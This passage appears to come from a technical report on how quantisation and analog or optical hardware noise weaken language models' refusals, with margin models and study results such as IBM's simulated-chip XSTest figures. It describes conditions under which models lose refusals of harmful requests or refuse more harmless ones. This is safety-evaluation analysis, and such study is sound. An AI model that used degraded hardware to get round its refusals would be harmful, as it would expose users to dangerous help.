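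Errors in attention alone can be enough to change a refusal. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights untouched and rounded only the key-value cache. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B answered 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1's perplexity rose to 31, but it answered only 1.7% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. A theory of fragile refusals has to explain why the model with the smaller rise in perplexity lost more of its refusals.

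### Most random errors miss the refusal direction

Suppose a layer with $d$ outputs computes $y = Wx$, and the hardware adds an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. Call the matrix of errors $E$. The output is then off by $e = Ex$. Each entry of $e$ is a sum of independent errors multiplied by the inputs, so it has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the input vector. With $d$ such entries, the whole error has a typical length of

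$$\lVert e\rVert \approx \sigma\lVert x\rVert\sqrt{d}$$

Now take a refusal direction $r$, scaled to length 1. The part of the error that lies along it is $\sum_i r_i e_i$, whose variance is

$$\sigma^2\lVert x\rVert^2\sum_i r_i^2 = \sigma^2\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The error along $r$ is therefore typically $\sigma\lVert x\rVert$, which is $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the total error. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, such as Llama 3.1 8B, that is 1/64, or 1.6%. The same calculation applies to detector noise if the noise is independent and equally large at every output.

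This protects refusals only if the refusal signal is larger than its small share of the noise, and Xu and colleagues point out that it might not be. If the refusal directions carry far less of the activations' energy (their squared length) than an average direction does, noise will swamp them while most other directions are still readable. They calculate that a share of 0.1% to 1% of the average would explain why refusals can collapse while perplexity barely changes.

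Huang and colleagues' measurements suggest a much stronger signal, at least in another part of the network. In the official Llama model, the cosine between the activations and the refusal direction averaged about 0.30 on harmful and jailbreak prompts. The direction's share of the energy is the square of the cosine, about 9%, or roughly 365 times the average share of 1/4,096. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 activations per token, the cosine on plainly harmful requests was only 0.037, but that still gives a share 3.5 times the average. These figures come from the activations passed between layers, whereas Xu and colleagues rounded the keys and values inside attention, so both accounts could be right.

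Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that an analog processor that matches 4-bit weights makes an average error of about 7% of its average output. If a random error 7% as long as the activations were added to them in the Llama model, its component along the refusal direction would be about 0.11% of the activations' length, compared with 30% for the refusal signal. That is a relative error of 0.4%, and in Gemma it would be about 4%. Even 64 independent errors would add up to only eight times as much as one. But the calculation leaves out the rest of the network. Later layers can turn an error in some other direction into one that affects refusal, and a small error may be enough to change the response to a borderline request.

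Structured errors need not follow the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule. If the laser flickers and makes every output 2% brighter, the refusal signal changes by the full 2%, although the normalisation that follows may cancel part of that. Rounding can be worse, because one very large activation can set the scale for its whole block, as in Lightmatter's number format, so that small values round to zero. If the refusal signal consists of such values, the rounding error is the exact opposite of the signal and cancels it. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in some models, where finer scales restored most of the refusals. At the most sensitive layer, the rounding error was 8.2 times more strongly aligned with the refusal direction in a model that finer scales did little to help than in one they did help.

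Testers can't detect this kind of damage just by checking that the refusal direction still exists. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146*, from a project that tests quantised models, found the direction preserved even in configurations that failed behavioural tests. One possible explanation is that $r$ depends only on the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. If an error shifts all activations by the same amount away from refusal, it weakens every refusal but leaves $r$ unchanged, because both averages shift equally.

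Measuring the strength of the signal prompt by prompt is better, but still not enough to predict compliance. Kaya did this for 15 altered versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found no significant correlation between the change in signal and the change in compliance. The correlation was moderate for 14 versions of Llama 3.2 3B, but the version whose behaviour changed most had moved the wrong way along the direction.

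### Refusal as a margin

A simpler model leaves out the internal geometry and uses only how close the decision was. Suppose a reply can open only with a refusal or an answer, and let the margin $m$ be the natural logarithm of the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of an answer. A margin of 2 means an 88% chance of refusing, 0.5 means 62%, and a negative margin means an answer is more likely than a refusal. If the software always picks the more probable opening, the sign of $m$ alone determines whether the reply opens with a refusal.

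Now let hardware errors add Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ to the margin. A refusal with margin $m$ turns into an answer if the noise falls below $-m$, which has probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-m/s)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For a request that the model answers, the same formula with $|m|$ gives the chance that it becomes a refusal.

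In an invented set of 100 harmful prompts, the model refuses 20 at margin 0.5 and 62 at margin 2, a refusal rate of 82%. It answers 10 at margin −0.5 and 8 at margin −2.

With $s = 0.5$, the prompts at 0.5 and −0.5 are one standard deviation from the boundary, so each has a 15.9% chance of flipping. The others are four standard deviations away and almost never flip. On average the model loses 3.2 refusals and gains 1.6, a net loss of about 1.6.

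With $s = 1$, the close prompts flip 30.9% of the time and the distant ones 2.3%. The model loses 7.6 refusals and gains 3.3, for a net loss of about 4.3. If the noise in the margin grows in proportion to the noise in the hardware, going from $s = 0.5$ to $s = 1$ corresponds to losing one effective bit.

The refusal rate falls in this example because the model refuses most of the borderline prompts before noise is added. Another model with the same refusal rate can respond to the same noise in the opposite way. Suppose it also refuses 82 prompts, 10 at margin 0.5 and 72 at 2, and answers 15 at −0.5 and 3 at −2. With $s = 0.5$ it has a net gain of 0.8 refusals. With $s = 1$ the refusals it loses and gains cancel almost exactly, although more than nine prompts have switched between refusal and answer.

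If the margins are spread smoothly, the difference between individual changes and the net change becomes clearer. Let $\rho(m)$ be the number of prompts per unit of margin. For small $s$,

$$\text{prompts changed} \approx 0.80\,\rho(0)\,s, \qquad \text{net refusals lost} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho'(0)\,s^2$$

The number of changed prompts depends on how many are near the boundary, and the net loss of refusals depends on the slope $\rho'(0)$, which measures how much more crowded the refusing side is than the answering side. With $\rho(0) = 10$ and $\rho'(0) = 8$, noise of 0.5 changes about four prompts, for a net loss of one refusal. Halving the noise changes about two prompts and reduces the net loss to a quarter of a refusal.

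Mild rounding has roughly this effect in practice. When Kaya rounded three small chat models to 8 bits and forced their replies to open compliantly, the judge's labels changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of harmful prompts. The rates of harmful output changed by at most about one percentage point, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

The formula also applies to exam questions, since their answers have margins too. Noise with no preferred direction should therefore damage refusals more than accuracy only if harmful prompts sit closer to their boundary than exam questions do. Plain requests for dangerous help probably have wide margins in a well-trained model. Jailbreaks should have narrower ones because people write them to get past a refusal, so a safety test made up only of plain requests could miss most of the effect. Harmless questions that sound dangerous also sit near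 the boundary, and noise could make the model refuse them.

### Many chips, many runs

So far $s$ has covered both static error and dynamic noise, but they have different consequences. With static error, every prompt meets the same error matrix $E$. For two prompts with inputs $x$ and $x'$ at some layer, the errors along the refusal direction have the correlation

$$\text{corr} = \frac{x\cdot x'}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert}$$

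which is just the cosine between the inputs. Prompts that look alike to the layer get nearly the same error. If a chip wrongly answers one request for help with a poison, it will probably answer the reworded version as well.

As an extreme case, suppose that all 100 prompts in the first example get the same error on any one chip, and that this error varies from chip to chip with $s = 1$. The average net loss across chips is still 4.3 refusals. But about 31% of the chips lose 20 or more, another 31% gain 10 or more, and the remaining 38% behave exactly like the original. A manufacturer that tests one chip and finds no change therefore learns little about the others. Real prompts are less alike, so real chips should differ less.

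The same prompts may be fragile on many chips. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of rounding methods and found that their errors across text samples had an average correlation of 0.82. If inaccurately set optical weights behave similarly, prompts that fail on one chip would be good first tests for the next. But rounding methods all approximate the same weights, whereas manufacturing faults on two chips may be unrelated.

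Dynamic noise is more like the randomness that chatbots already use when they pick each token. Software usually controls this with a temperature $T$, where zero means always taking the likeliest token and higher values allow more variety. In the two-opening model, sampling at temperature $T$ is the same as adding a random number with standard deviation $\pi T/\sqrt{3}$, or about $1.81\,T$, to the margin and then checking its sign. Independent noise from the chip adds to the variance, so the combination behaves roughly like sampling at

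$$T_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{T^2 + 3s^2/\pi^2}$$

At a temperature of 1, chip noise of $s = 0.5$ raises the effective temperature to only 1.04, and $s = 1$ raises it to 1.14, so a chatbot that samples at this temperature would hardly change. At a temperature of zero, the same noise levels act like temperatures of 0.28 and 0.55, so replies can vary even at that setting.

The comparison with temperature is inexact because sampling randomness affects only the choice of token, whereas dynamic noise alters the activations and the key-value cache, through which it can affect later tokens. Dynamic noise can also produce a systematic shift. Clipping, for instance, cuts off the high side of a fluctuation but not the low side, so noise that averages zero before clipping may not average zero afterward.

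### Testing the margin model

Digital quantisation offers the most evidence, because researchers can compare a model's margins before and after rounding. Several experiments support what should be the theory's safest claim, that small errors flip close decisions but not clear ones. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examines the model Clef-flash, which was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of its questions. Those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed decisions, depending on the number format. In one 4-bit format, the decision changed on only 11 of the 18,125 questions where the model had been at least 90% confident.

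The Gaussian curve sometimes fits too. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) covers two models that fill in several tokens at once rather than writing left to right. When weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits, token choices with a margin below 0.1 changed 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected if noise decides near-ties at random.

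The prediction is less accurate for refusals. Razan and Shivam (2026), in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*, compared real 4-bit rounding with isotropic weight noise, which favours no direction. According to Kaya's summary, rounding broke the model's weakest refusals, as the theory predicts, but it broke more refusals than the noise model predicted.

A study of 16 models suggests one reason. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, proposed that rounding changes a margin $m$ roughly to

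$$m' = c\,m + b$$

with $c$ usually below 1, as *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes their result. Rounding, on this account, mainly shrinks margins. Shrinking alone never changes the sign of a margin, but it makes any remaining noise more dangerous. A margin of $cm$ with noise $s$ flips as often as the original margin with noise $s/c$. If margins shrink by half, a theory that considers only the noise will predict 4.8 changed prompts in the first example when the real number is 10.8.

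The offset $b$ can matter more because it shifts all the prompts in the same direction. The table applies each kind of change to the first example.

| What happens to the margins | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Noise, $s = 0.5$ | 3.2 | 1.6 | 80.4 |
| Noise, $s = 1$ | 7.6 | 3.3 | 77.7 |
| Noise, $s = 0.5$, and margins halved | 7.6 | 3.3 | 77.7 |
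| Noise, $s = 0.5$, and margins lowered by 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.2 | 72.1 |
| Noise, $s = 0.5$, and margins raised by 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 86.6 |

An offset of this kind occurred in *Sirius-Tiamat*, which tests a network that makes a decision in a single pass instead of writing text. When the network's weights were rounded, $c$ stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so there was almost no shrinkage, but $b$ fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. In a chat model, an upward shift in the refusal margin would look like an improvement on harmful prompts, but it would also raise over-refusal if it affected harmless prompts in the same way.

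For ordinary token choices, offsets seem to be rare. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. In the median copy, the margin moved down in 50.4% of close decisions, almost exactly half. For the same overall change in a model's predictions, most compression methods also moved margins about as far as random weight noise did. This need not conflict with Razan and Shivam's finding, because a rounding error can change the predictions more than a random weight error of the same size. Refusals may also be less typical token choices than those in the mathematics, exam questions and encyclopaedia text that Felicio used. Experiments that compare rounding error with random noise of the same size can help separate these explanations.

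Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the flip formula on reward models, which score replies and often supply the signal for safety training. For each model they measured $s$ directly, as the standard deviation of the change in margin after 4-bit rounding. The formula overpredicted the number of changed decisions in all 30 combinations of model and rounding method, typically by 20% to 45%. In one model, the changes nearly cancelled out. Of 2,985 decisions, 60 went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

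The formula did worse on language models that judge replies by choosing "A" or "B". For one of them, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Many of the extra changes were in decisions with margins three to five times as large as $s$, where Gaussian noise would flip at most about one in 700. A chat model also chooses between output tokens when it refuses, so this failure is probably more relevant to refusals than the formula's success with reward models.

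Zero-mean noise can't flip more than half of a model's refusals, however strong it is, because $\Phi(-m/s)$ is below 50% for every positive margin. When Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of Gemma 2 9B to 3 bits, the model lost 0.8% of its refusals, and at 2 bits it lost 91.8%. If all its refusals had the same margin, a 0.8% loss would mean that margin was 2.4 times the noise. Going from 3 bits to 2 makes the rounding steps about 2.3 times larger, so the formula predicts a loss of around 15%. The actual loss was far higher and exceeded the 50% limit, so the rounding must have systematically lowered the margins.

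At 2 bits, another model in the same study, Yi 1.5 9B, complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused before rounding. It also refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%. In the formula, $c$ had fallen close to zero, so the margin after rounding depended little on the margin before.

A laboratory that ran a chat model on an optical chip could estimate $c$, $b$ and $s$ from the probabilities of the first token, without judging any replies. Repeating each prompt on the chip would give the dynamic part of $s$. Comparing the averages with results from a digital machine would give $c$, $b$ and the static part. Repeating the measurements on a second chip would show how much of the offset comes from the design and how much from the individual chip.

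## Simulated chip noise in instruction-tuned models

Without such measurements from an optical chip, the nearest evidence comes from *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), in which IBM researchers added the weight errors of a real analog chip to two chat models in software and counted refusals with and without them. The models were Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with about 1 billion. Both are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests, and both decline most harmful ones.

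### The noise of a 64-core memory chip

The errors come from IBM's Hermes chip, which stores weights as conductances in phase-change memory. To write a weight, the hardware sets the conductance, reads it back and corrects it over several rounds. The remaining error is called programming noise, and it is the chip's largest source of error. It is static, meaning it stays the same until the cell is rewritten.

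Büchel and colleagues fitted a curve to measurements from all 64 cores. If the weight $w$ and the standard deviation of its error $\sigma$ are both percentages of the largest weight, the curve is

$$\sigma(w) = 2.11 + 0.245\,w - 0.00306\,w^2 + 0.0000123\,w^3$$

The typical error is 2.1% of the largest weight for a weight of zero, 4.3% for a weight one-tenth the size of the largest, and 8.3% for the largest weight itself. Larger weights get larger errors, but smaller weights have larger errors relative to their size, so a weight one-tenth the size of the largest is typically off by 43% of its own value.

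To simulate a chip, the researchers added a random error to every stored weight in the model. They repeated each test with ten sets of random errors, each of which can stand for one chip. The noise affected only multiplications by stored weights. Attention scores, activation functions and the key-value cache stayed in 16-bit digital arithmetic. The unmodified models also had no converter rounding, so their results isolate the effect of inaccurately set weights.

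### Refusals before and after

The safety test was XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts. Of these, 200 are harmful requests, such as how to burn down a house, and 250 only sound harmful. GPT-4 sorted the replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Partial refusals counted as refusals on the harmless prompts but not on the harmful ones.

| Model and measure | No noise | With noise | Change | Standard error |
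|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3: harmful-request refusal rate | 82.0% | 73.3% ± 6.7 | −8.7 | 2.1 |
| Phi-3: over-refusal rate | 18.4% | 11.4% ± 4.4 | −7.0 | 1.4 |
| Phi-3: gap between the two rates | 63.6 | 61.9 | −1.7 | |
| Phi-3: average accuracy, nine tests | 70.0% | 62.0% | −8.0 | |
| Phi-3: GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.9% | 58.5% ± 8.1 | −21.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama: harmful-request refusal rate | 77.0% | 79.1% ± 8.7 | +2.1 | 2.7 |
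| Llama: over-refusal rate | 8.0% | 11.4% ± 4.1 | +3.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama: gap between the two rates | 69.0 | 67.7 | −1.3 | |
| Llama: average accuracy, nine tests | 45.5% | 35.7% | −9.8 | |
| Llama: GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.8% | 22.6% ± 1.7 | −23.2 | 0.5 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the ten draws, according to the paper's checklist. Dividing them by $\sqrt{10}$ gives the standard errors in the last column, which indicate how far the average of ten simulated chips may be from the average of many. Phi-3's two refusal rates fell by 4.1 and 5.0 standard errors, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's refusals of harmful requests rose by less than one standard error, which could easily be chance. Its over-refusals rose by 2.7 standard errors, so that increase is probably real. The standard errors cover only the variation between chips. Every run used the same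 450 prompts, and a different set might give different averages.

Noise made Phi-3 more likely to answer both harmful and harmless prompts, and the gap between its two refusal rates barely changed. Büchel and colleagues report no spread for the gap. If the two rates varied independently from chip to chip, the gap's standard error would be about 2.5 points for Phi-3 and 3.0 for Llama, and neither model's decrease would be distinguishable from zero. The standard error is smaller if chips that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones, so a small real decrease is possible.

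A simple difference between percentages can mislead when one rate is close to 0 or 100%. Psychologists who study detection tasks use a measure that avoids this problem:

$$d' = z(\text{harmful-request refusal rate}) - z(\text{over-refusal rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means better separation of harmful from harmless prompts. With noise, $d'$ went from 1.82 to 1.83 for Phi-3 and from 2.14 to 2.01 for Llama. On this measure, Phi-3 separated the prompts as well with noise as without it, but its threshold for refusing had moved.

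In the margin model, noise with no preferred direction tends to pull both refusal rates towards 50%. Phi-3's over-refusal rate moved away from 50%, which suggests that the noise lowered Phi-3's refusal margins overall. Llama moved slightly the other way, and two models are too few to tell which direction is more common.

The scoring counts a garbled reply as a partial refusal, which lowers the refusal rate on harmful prompts and raises it on harmless ones. Garbling therefore can't explain why Phi-3 refused fewer harmless prompts, but it could explain some of the 8.7-point drop in refusals of harmful ones. Büchel and colleagues did not publish an attack success rate that would settle whether it does.

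### Compared with accuracy

Phi-3's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by about as many points as its average accuracy, and by less than half as many points as its mathematics score. Llama's mathematics score halved, but its refusal rate did not clearly fall.

Llama's average accuracy understates the damage, because most of the tests are multiple-choice and the model was not far above guessing to begin with. Guessing would score about 24% on average over the nine tests. Phi-3 lost 17% of its accuracy above that level, and Llama lost 45%. By contrast, the gap between Llama's refusal rates fell only from 69.0 to 67.7.

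This fits the earlier argument that noise should damage long calculations before refusals, but the comparison covers only one noise level. Büchel and colleagues also measured Phi-3's accuracy at higher levels of chip noise, and it fell to about 50% at 1.5 times the noise and 34% at twice the noise. They did not repeat XSTest at those levels, so it is unknown whether the refusal gap persists when accuracy falls this far.

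### Differences between simulated chips

The averages hide large differences from one simulated chip to another. Suppose each prompt switched between refusal and answer independently of the others. With 200 harmful prompts and an average refusal rate $p$ of 73.3%, the rate would then vary between chips by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{200}} \approx 3.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The actual standard deviation was 6.7 points for Phi-3 and 8.7 for Llama. Prompts must therefore have tended to switch together, as one would expect if a static error pushes similar prompts in the same direction. An inconsistent judge could also add some variation, but probably not much, since the same judge scored the retrained versions of both models and their refusal rates varied by only about 2.5 points.

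If Llama's refusal rates follow a normal curve, about 40% of chips would refuse fewer harmful prompts than the original digital model, even though the average rose. About one chip in twelve would be more than 10 points below the original. For Phi-3, only about one chip in ten would refuse as many harmful prompts as the digital model. A manufacturer would need to test several devices to see this variation.

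### Models retrained for noise

Büchel and colleagues also retrained both models to tolerate the hardware, which is where the paper's title comes from. Their hardware-aware training has several parts:

- The original model writes the training text itself, 20 billion tokens of it, by sampling one token after another from a blank start.
- A copy of the model learns to reproduce the original's probabilities for each next token, a method called distillation.
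- In every forward pass, the software adds Gaussian noise to the copy's weights, scaled to the largest weight in each output channel.
- After every update, the software clips weights that lie more than a few standard deviations from zero.
- Simulated 8-bit converters round the inputs and outputs. The training adjusts the input ranges, which then stay fixed, and all layers share one setting for the output range.

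The noise step can be written as

$$W_{\text{noisy}} = W + \gamma\,\max|W|\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a fresh standard normal number for each weight, and $\gamma$ is 0.02 for Phi-3 and 0.03 for Llama. Training Phi-3 this way took about 230 hours on 96 graphics processors.

Clipping the weights helped more than adding noise during training. In a shorter training run, clipping raised Phi-3's accuracy on noisy chips by 2.5 points, and training noise added another 0.5. The chip scales all weights to the largest one, so a few very large weights force the rest into small conductances, where the relative error is worst. Clipping these outliers lets the other weights use more of the available range. Distillation helped even more, as a copy trained on ordinary web text without it had an average accuracy 8 points lower than with it.

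The table also includes quantisation-aware training, which makes a model robust to having its weights rounded to 4 bits but does not add analog noise. Each pair of figures shows the result without noise, then with it.

| Model | Harmful-request refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, unmodified | 82.0% → 73.3% ± 6.7 | 18.4% → 11.4% ± 4.4 | 70.0% → 62.0% |
| Phi-3, hardware-aware | 81.5% → 80.7% ± 2.5 | 16.0% → 16.5% ± 3.1 | 68.4% → 66.2% |
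| Phi-3, quantisation-aware | 84.5% → 82.0% ± 3.3 | 19.2% → 17.2% ± 1.8 | 65.7% → 60.6% |
| Llama, unmodified | 77.0% → 79.1% ± 8.7 | 8.0% → 11.4% ± 4.1 | 45.5% → 35.7% |
| Llama, hardware-aware | 88.5% → 87.5% ± 2.4 | 16.4% → 16.7% ± 4.3 | 43.2% → 40.9% |
| Llama, quantisation-aware | 94.5% → 92.6% ± 2.1 | 29.6% → 30.7% ± 5.7 | 40.2% → 37.9% |

Noise hardly changed the average refusal rates of the models with hardware-aware training, even though these models also ran with 8-bit converters. The four changes range from −1.0 to +0.5 points, with standard errors of 0.7 to 1.3. The spread between chips also shrank, from 6.7 to 2.5 points for Phi-3's refusals of harmful requests and from 8.7 to 2.4 for Llama's.

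But the retraining changed Llama's behaviour more than the noise had. Without any noise, retraining raised its refusals of harmful requests from 77.0% to 88.5% and its over-refusals from 8.0% to 16.4%. Quantisation-aware training raised them to 94.5% and 29.6%. Phi-3 changed much less. A company that retrains a model for analog hardware should therefore repeat its safety tests on the retrained model before moving it to the chip. Otherwise, it won't know whether the retraining or the chip caused a change.

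A retrained model may also score like the original but work differently. According to *ABNAT* (2026), a study of attention in noisy transformers, ordinary training with noise can restore the right answers while leaving attention patterns different from the clean model's. Such a model could match the original on XSTest but respond differently to unfamiliar jailbreaks, which XSTest does not cover.

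### Reasoning breaks down first

Other groups have simulated similar hardware without testing refusals, but their results help show how models might fail as noise grows. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs on Memristors?*, simulated resistive memory, in which a voltage sets how well each cell conducts. They split the weights of Qwen3 0.6B, a small chat model, into 64-by-64 blocks and added Gaussian noise scaled to the largest weight in each block. They also flipped random bits in the stored weights to represent defective cells.

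| Noise, as a share of the largest weight | Instruction following (IFEval) | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| 0.5% | 56.8% | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0% | 53.6% | 23.7% | 40.5% |
| 1.5% | 49.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% |
| 2.0% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 11.4% |

At the highest noise level, the model kept 70% of its instruction-following score but only 22% of its mathematics score. Refusing is more like following an instruction than solving a long problem, so this result agrees with the IBM results.

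The science score of 14.7% is below the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions, which suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in mathematics when they had another AI model classify the errors. Failures to give any final answer rose from about 5% of errors at the lowest noise level to 52% at the highest. The replies also became very long and repetitive, which raised the simulated chip's energy use on the mathematics test to 2.63 joules, compared with 1.43 for a graphics processor.

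Qwen3 can also write out its reasoning before it answers. This improved its mathematics score at noise levels up to 1%, but at 2% the model left its reasoning section almost empty and then repeated stock phrases. If a model depends on such reasoning to recognise disguised harmful requests, noise could make it miss them while it still declines undisguised ones, though nobody appears to have tested this.

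At still higher noise, a refusal rate means little because the model's output can be close to random text, which neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with it. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024) used weight noise of 6.7% in most of their experiments. They had to lower it to 3.0% to train Llama 3.1 8B by rewarding its better answers, because at 6.7% the model's first attempts were often close to random.

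In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3 8B partly on real analog hardware. A cluster of 16 flash-memory chips computed the matrix products with stored weights, and the other operations ran digitally. The model's score on GSM8K fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. This loss of 23.6 points is close to the losses of 21.4 and 23.2 points in IBM's simulation, although the noise and the models differ.

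Feng and colleagues also tested LLaDA, a model of about the same size that starts with blanks and fills them in over many rounds. It lost only 7.4 points. Llama must choose each token before writing the next, so an early mistake affects everything after it, while LLaDA can leave uncertain tokens until later. In a much smaller model of LLaDA's type, forcing a token choice in the first round led to a later mismatch of 0.835, compared with 0.265 when the choice was delayed until round 8. A refusal in an ordinary chat model is also an early choice, so it would be worth testing whether models like LLaDA keep more of their refusals under noise.

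### Sensitive parts and sensitive inputs

In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian (2026) simulated phase-change memory and switched the noise on in one transformer component at a time. The query, key and value projections, the matrix products that prepare activations for attention, were the most sensitive. The feed-forward layers were less sensitive. When every component was noisy, attention became more scattered, especially in the later layers, and accuracy fell more on long inputs than on short ones.

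They ran these component tests on models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which label text or find answers in it and cannot refuse a request. When Zong and colleagues copied weights between models, the feed-forward weights restored more refusals than the attention weights did. If the same pattern of fragility holds in chat models, the parts that matter most for refusals may be among the less fragile ones.

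Wu and colleagues' results seem to contradict this ranking, but the difference may only reflect that feed-forward layers have more weights. They tried to reduce noise by storing several copies of a component and averaging the outputs. At 2% noise, four copies of the feed-forward layers raised the mathematics score from 11.4% to 30.1%, while four copies of the attention layers raised it only to 25.1%. The feed-forward copies added 118 square millimetres of chip area and the attention copies added 85, so both gained about 0.16 points per square millimetre.

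Rahman and Qian also tested Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Each model lost 2.6 points at medium noise. In IBM's simulation, Phi-3 lost 2.1 points on the same test, but Llama lost 16.8. The two groups used different prompts and noise settings, and Rahman and Qian's version of Llama had 8-bit weights. The loss in one simulation therefore doesn't reliably predict the loss in another, and the same caution applies to IBM's refusal figures.

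Some inputs also fail more often than others. Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, looked for a way to predict which ones. For each input $x$, they measured how sharply the gradient of the model's loss $L$ (its error on that input) changes when the input changes slightly:

$$\text{curvature}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert \nabla_x L(x + h v_i) - \nabla_x L(x)\bigr\rVert$$

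The $v_i$ are random directions and $h$ is a small step. A failure was an input that the model classified correctly in digital arithmetic but wrongly with simulated analog noise. In one test with small photographs in 100 categories, 1.3% of inputs in the lowest-curvature tenth failed, compared with 13.8% in the highest-curvature tenth. The ranking held for converter rounding, weight noise and phase-change-memory noise.

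These models were all image classifiers, so the result may not transfer to prompts. If it does, testers could calculate the curvature for thousands of prompts on a digital machine and run the most vulnerable ones on the chip first. They would need to adapt the method, because there are no small steps between text tokens. They could apply the steps to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and use the digital model's decision to refuse or answer as the correct label.

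### From memory cells to light

The IBM result applies most directly to optical chips that hold their weights in place, because their weight errors are also static. Optical weights have a limited range too, so clipping outliers should also help. In systems that send the weights through a modulator for every operation, some of the large variation between IBM's simulated chips would instead appear between repeated runs on one chip.

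Feng and colleagues compared a fixed set of weight errors with errors redrawn in every round of generation and found that neither was systematically better. But they measured accuracy, and only in models that fill in blanks, so redrawn errors could still affect refusals differently from fixed ones.

A rough conversion helps to compare the noise levels. On IBM's chip, the average signal-to-noise ratio of Phi-3's weights is 12 decibels, which means a typical error is about a quarter of the weight. If the errors are independent, each output of a matrix product is also off by about a quarter of its typical size. Suppose an optical chip has a range of 3.1 standard deviations on either side of zero, the best setting that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues found. It would be equally noisy at

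$$\log_2\frac{2 \times 3.1}{0.25\,\sqrt{12}} \approx 2.8$$

effective bits by the stricter definition, or 4.6 by the looser one that most demonstrations use. By this estimate, several published optical chips are about as noisy as IBM's memory chip or somewhat cleaner. The calculation matches only the size of the error, and static and dynamic errors of the same size may affect refusals differently.

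Converter errors carry over almost unchanged, and they can be severe. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs, and its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 27.0%. They raised accuracy to 72.2% by rearranging the calculation so that large values were spread more evenly before they reached the analog hardware. On an ideal computer the rearranged model gives the same results as the original, so this method, unlike IBM's retraining, should not by itself change refusals. The IBM safety results assume 8-bit converters or none, and could be very different at 6 bits or fewer.

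Other parts of these simulations are specific to memory devices. Phase-change cells, for example, gradually lose conductance. In IBM's simulation of this drift, unmodified Phi-3's score on medical exam questions fell from 43.5% one minute after programming to 29.3% a year later. Optical settings drift as the temperature rises and falls, and the operator can recalibrate them. The bits that Wu and colleagues flipped represent memory cells stuck at one value, a fault that photodetectors and modulators do not have in the same form.

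The IBM test also leaves out several errors that matter in optics, including photon noise, laser flicker and leakage between wavelengths. Rahman and Qian did add random noise to every output, which resembles detector noise, but they always combined it with weight noise. The IBM test also handled attention digitally, whereas some optical designs multiply activations by activations in light, which would expose the model to errors that were absent when Phi-3 and Llama were tested on XSTest. Simulations in *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) suggest that this could do considerable harm. With analog noise in the key-value cache, average perplexity across several models was 33.91, and protecting selected parts of the cache reduced it to 11.95.

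## Random noise added to weights and activations

IBM's simulation disturbed only the stored weights, but an optical chip also adds noise to the results it reads out. Several groups have added random noise to the weights or activations of chat models without modelling any particular chip. This approach is cruder, since real errors depend on the hardware, but it lets researchers raise the noise gradually and see what fails first.

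### From noise levels to effective bits

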